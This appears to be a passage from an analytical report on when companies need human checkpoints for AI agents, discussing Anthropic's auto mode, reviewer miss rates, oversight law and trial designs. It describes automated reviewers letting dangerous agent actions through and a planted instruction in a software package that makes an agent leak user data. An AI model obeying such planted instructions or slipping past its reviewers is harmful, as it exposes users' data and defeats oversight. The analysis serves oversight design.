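That something else may be an automated reviewer, in which case a person who reviews after it adds value only by stopping what it misses. In the deletion example, the human checkpoint is worth its 610 euros a year only if the automated reviewer misses more than about 20% of the bad deletions. Claude Code's automated reviewer missed 11% of the plainly dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers. But in the test by Ji, Li and colleagues, where instructions were vague, it let through 70% of the reviewed actions that it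 should have stopped. A deletion based on the words "please cancel" is more like the cases in the second test. The 20% threshold is also based on the person catching 75% of what the automated reviewer misses, which is optimistic if those cases are hard for everyone.

### Anthropic's change of default

Anthropic has replaced most permission prompts with an automated reviewer by default for a very large number of users. On 7 August 2026, it announced that new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in this "auto mode" from 14 August. On 22 October, it added that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on those plans the following week. The Claude Code change has since reached every plan, but according to Anthropic's documentation, sessions in organisations configured for HIPAA, the US law on health data, start with manual approval unless someone chooses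 another mode.

Anthropic's reasons match several terms of the formula. Users approved nearly every prompt, and the paid testers caught few dangerous commands, so the catch rate was low. The prompts interrupted people dozens or hundreds of times a day, and each one held up the agent. Without them, agents can work on large tasks for hours. Anthropic also reports that people on Team and Enterprise plans who adopted auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests. This figure is weaker evidence, because people who chose the mode may have been more productive anyway, and a pull request isn't necessarily useful.

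Many users had also found ways around the prompts. The software company Gusto adopted auto mode because approval fatigue was pushing its engineers towards skipping permission checks entirely, so the realistic alternative to automated review for them was no review. Since mid-May, the automated reviewer has blocked something in about 10% of Gusto's sessions, but that figure doesn't measure how many of the blocks were correct. The new default does less for people who had already turned off all checks in their settings. Claude Code may offer them the switch once, but their setting stays if they decline.

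The change moved some human decisions rather than simply removing them. By default, the automated reviewer blocks live deployments, mass deletion in cloud storage and forced overwrites of shared code. The user can lift many such blocks in conversation, but according to Anthropic's documentation, the message must name the action and what makes it dangerous. For example, the user has to name the branch that the agent may overwrite, so "you can force-push" is not enough. The approval normally covers one action. This may be a better checkpoint than the prompt it replaced, because users have to know which branch they mean to name it, whereas they could click "approve" without reading. No published experiment has tested that.

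Auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working without stopping to ask clarifying questions. If the agent doesn't ask whether the user means the order or the account, for example, the user loses a useful checkpoint, and the loss won't appear in any approval log. Users who rely on such questions need to ask for them in their instructions.

### The comparison of flagged sessions

Anthropic supported the change with data from real use as well as the experiment. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had requested the harmful action. Serious harm meant a severity score of at least 7 out of 10. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly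 requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The gap remained at every severity level tested.

These rates are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic does not report how many sessions it flagged in either mode. If its safety systems flagged 100 of 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of 10,000 automated ones, then at Anthropic's rates about 6 manual sessions and 7 automated ones would contain serious harm, making auto mode slightly worse. Auto mode could have more flagged sessions if blocked attempts often triggered a flag without any harm being done. If the systems flagged auto mode less often than manual mode, its advantage across all sessions would be larger than its advantage among flagged sessions.

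People also chose their mode, since auto mode was not yet the default. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer uses auto mode for all coding but returns to manual review when the work affects other teams. If many people do this, manual sessions contain more of the work that can cause serious harm, so manual review would look worse even if it were as good as auto mode. Accounts that agree to share data may also differ from those that don't, particularly if companies with sensitive systems tend to refuse.

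Under "manual approval", a harmful action may have run without a person approving it. Many users have set rules that let shell commands run without a prompt, and auto mode suspends the broadest of these rules. That suspension could explain part of the gap between the two modes, in which case a company could get some of the benefit by deleting the rules and keeping its human reviewers.

The grading could also bias the comparison in auto mode's favor, because the model that graded the sessions may miss some of the same harm as the model that reviews actions. However, auto mode sessions may run longer, which would give an agent more chances to do harm in each one and make auto mode look worse than it is.

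Because these biases work in different directions, the comparison can't show how much safer auto mode is, or show on its own that it is safer at all. It does agree with the experiment, where everyone faced the same kind of test. A stronger comparison would give auto mode to a random half of the users who had no preference and delay it for the rest, then grade a random sample of sessions from both groups, whether or not they were flagged.

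### The commands that automated review still misses

On 8 August 2026, the programmer Simon Willison accepted that auto mode was better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but noted that it still failed to stop 11% of the dangerous commands. He also wanted more independent confirmation of its resistance to planted instructions. In one of his examples, a software package tells the agent to download model files before running its tests, and the download tool secretly sends out the user's data. The command looks like an ordinary step, so any reviewer would have little reason to stop it.

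An 11% miss rate is more serious when agents attempt harmful actions more often or when those actions do more damage. If one in every 10,000 actions an agent attempts is harmful, the reviewer lets through about one harmful action per 90,000 attempted. That rate may be acceptable when the agent can only damage files that a backup can restore, but not when it can damage the only copy of a company's customer database.

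Willison prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. In the formula, this reduces M without changing the catch rate. The invented company could replace permanent deletion with a deactivation that staff can reverse for 30 days. If that cut the average harm of a mistake from 2,000 euros to 200, the checkpoint would prevent only 300 euros of harm a year at a cost of 610, and the company could drop it. Anthropic describes isolating an agent's tools as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability.

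Anthropic advises keeping human review for high-stakes changes to live infrastructure, which fits the calculation for rare, irreversible actions. Its documentation likewise describes auto mode as suitable for tasks where the user trusts the general direction. But users have to apply this advice themselves, and someone who starts a session in the default mode and never adds an "ask" rule leaves many of these decisions to the automated reviewer.

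### Checkpoints that law or accountability requires

A company may have to keep a checkpoint that the formula would remove. In the EU, the main provision is Article 14 of the AI Act, which requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively (European Commission, *Article 14*). Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse it, and halt the system in a safe state.

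Article 14's clearest checkpoint is for remote biometric identification, such as recognising people in a crowd by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, even if tests showed that the second person almost never caught an error. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where they consider two checks disproportionate. Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each action, and it sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch.

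Most AI agents are not automatically high-risk. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that a system is high-risk if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, or if it is intended for use in one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. An agent that refunds late parcels would probably not qualify. They also find that providers must specify how people can oversee a system, but the Act does not clearly oblige deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to put all of those measures in place. Deployers do have to assign oversight to competent people and monitor the system.

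These duties do not apply yet. The EU moved them from August 2026 to December 2027 for systems in the listed areas, and to August 2028 for those in regulated products, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which made the change, cites delays in technical standards and national supervision. Companies have more time, but still little guidance on what counts as enough oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it is hard to define when oversight is effective, or when an overseer has recognised automation bias. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has published a guideline on Article 14, but it refers to the 2024 version of the Act.

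In version 1.5 of its framework for AI agents, published in May 2026, Singapore's IMDA suggests human approval for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and anything the user has asked to approve. Its example of unusual behaviour is an agent that picks a delivery route twice as long as the median. If the approval system fails or nobody is available to answer, the action should not run. IMDA offers these as good practices, and a company that applied them literally would soon overload its reviewers. IMDA's examples of irreversible actions include making payments and sending messages, which would cover every 12-euro refund and every letter at the invented company.

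Accountability can be a reason for a checkpoint even where the law doesn't require one. IMDA describes how the recruitment software company X0PA lets agents score and rank candidates but leaves shortlisting and final selection to people. A rejected candidate can then ask a person to explain the decision and reconsider it. The checkpoint makes this possible even if the recruiter seldom disagrees with the ranking, but a recruiter who is in no position to disagree would only be taking the blame for the agents' decision.

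A company can require checkpoints only where it has control. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems that one organisation governs from those where several organisations' agents interact under shared rules or on the open internet. If the invented company's agents order parts from a supplier's agents, the company can hold its own orders for approval, but it needs the supplier's agreement to add a checkpoint to the supplier's system.

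### A procedure for reviewing checkpoints

A company should reconsider a checkpoint whenever the conditions that justified it change. A new model, tool or permission can change how often agents make mistakes and how much harm they do. IMDA recommends defining in advance which changes trigger a review, because a change to one agent can affect others that depend on it. Other triggers should include an accident or near miss, a fall in the catch rate, a reviewer who is busy more than 70% of the time, and a new law. A supplier's update can matter as much as the company's own decisions, as Anthropic's change of default shows. Administrators who want to keep manual approval can fix the starting mode for their whole organisation. Agents can also improve gradually without setting off any trigger, so the company should review every checkpoint at least once a year.

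Before adding a checkpoint after an accident, managers should find out whether a reviewer at that point would have had the evidence to prevent it. For example, an extra step to approve refunds one at a time would not stop a duplicate that is visible only in the combined output, and it would take reviewers' attention from all other requests.

#### A trial with address changes

To test whether it can remove the checkpoint for address changes, the company could first have the software record which requests it would have let through, while people still decide every one. If this revealed no serious problem, the company could remove the checkpoint for a random half of jobs for 20 working days. Neither the staff nor the agents would choose which jobs go without review, so this test would avoid the main weakness of the flagged-session comparison.

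About 1,000 address changes would then go through without review. Under the earlier assumptions, these should lead to about 4 more lost parcels than the reviewed half, at a cost of 150 euros, while the company saves 570 euros in reviews, delays and false stops. The table lists what to watch.

| Measure | Expected result | Restore the checkpoint if |
|---|---|---|
| Extra lost parcels, compared with the reviewed half | About 4 | There are more than 14 |
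| Largest single loss | 40 euros | Any loss exceeds 500 euros |
| Address changes proposed per day | About 100 | The number doubles without explanation |
| Catch rate on planted tests in other requests | The same or higher | It falls, and nothing else explains the fall |

The limit of 14 parcels is roughly where the losses would cancel out the savings. A sudden rise in address changes could mean that thieves have noticed the missing check, so the company should react before parcels disappear. The same reviewer handles both halves, so comparing them can't show whether the lighter workload improves attention. To measure that, the company has to compare results on planted tests from before and during the trial, and collecting enough results may take several months.

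Complaints arrive late or never, so the company should wait before it counts the losses. It should also have someone examine a random sample of address changes from both halves without knowing which half each change came from.

#### Deletions need a different test

The same trial would be a bad way to decide about deletions. In three months without a checkpoint, the agents would delete about 25 accounts, and there is a 60% chance that none would be deleted wrongly. A trial with no mistakes would therefore be very little evidence that deletions are safe without a checkpoint, and any mistake would be permanent.

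The company can instead keep the person in place and test the automated reviewer with planted bad deletions that cannot take effect. If the reviewer caught all fourteen of fourteen, a miss rate above 20% would be implausible. In the earlier example, the human checkpoint stops being worthwhile once the miss rate falls to 20%. The tests would have to include both ambiguous requests like "please cancel" and acceptable deletions.

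#### Reversing the change

Before the trial starts, the company should write down the conditions for reversing the change, while nobody has a result to defend. It should also name someone who can restore the checkpoint immediately, preferably someone whose targets don't depend on how many requests the agents complete. Permanently removing the checkpoint is less urgent and can be decided at a meeting.

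A team can restore an approval prompt in minutes, but rebuilding the skill to answer it takes longer. The reviewers should therefore keep deciding a small share of address changes themselves during the trial and for some months afterwards, so that they can take the work back if the agents get worse.
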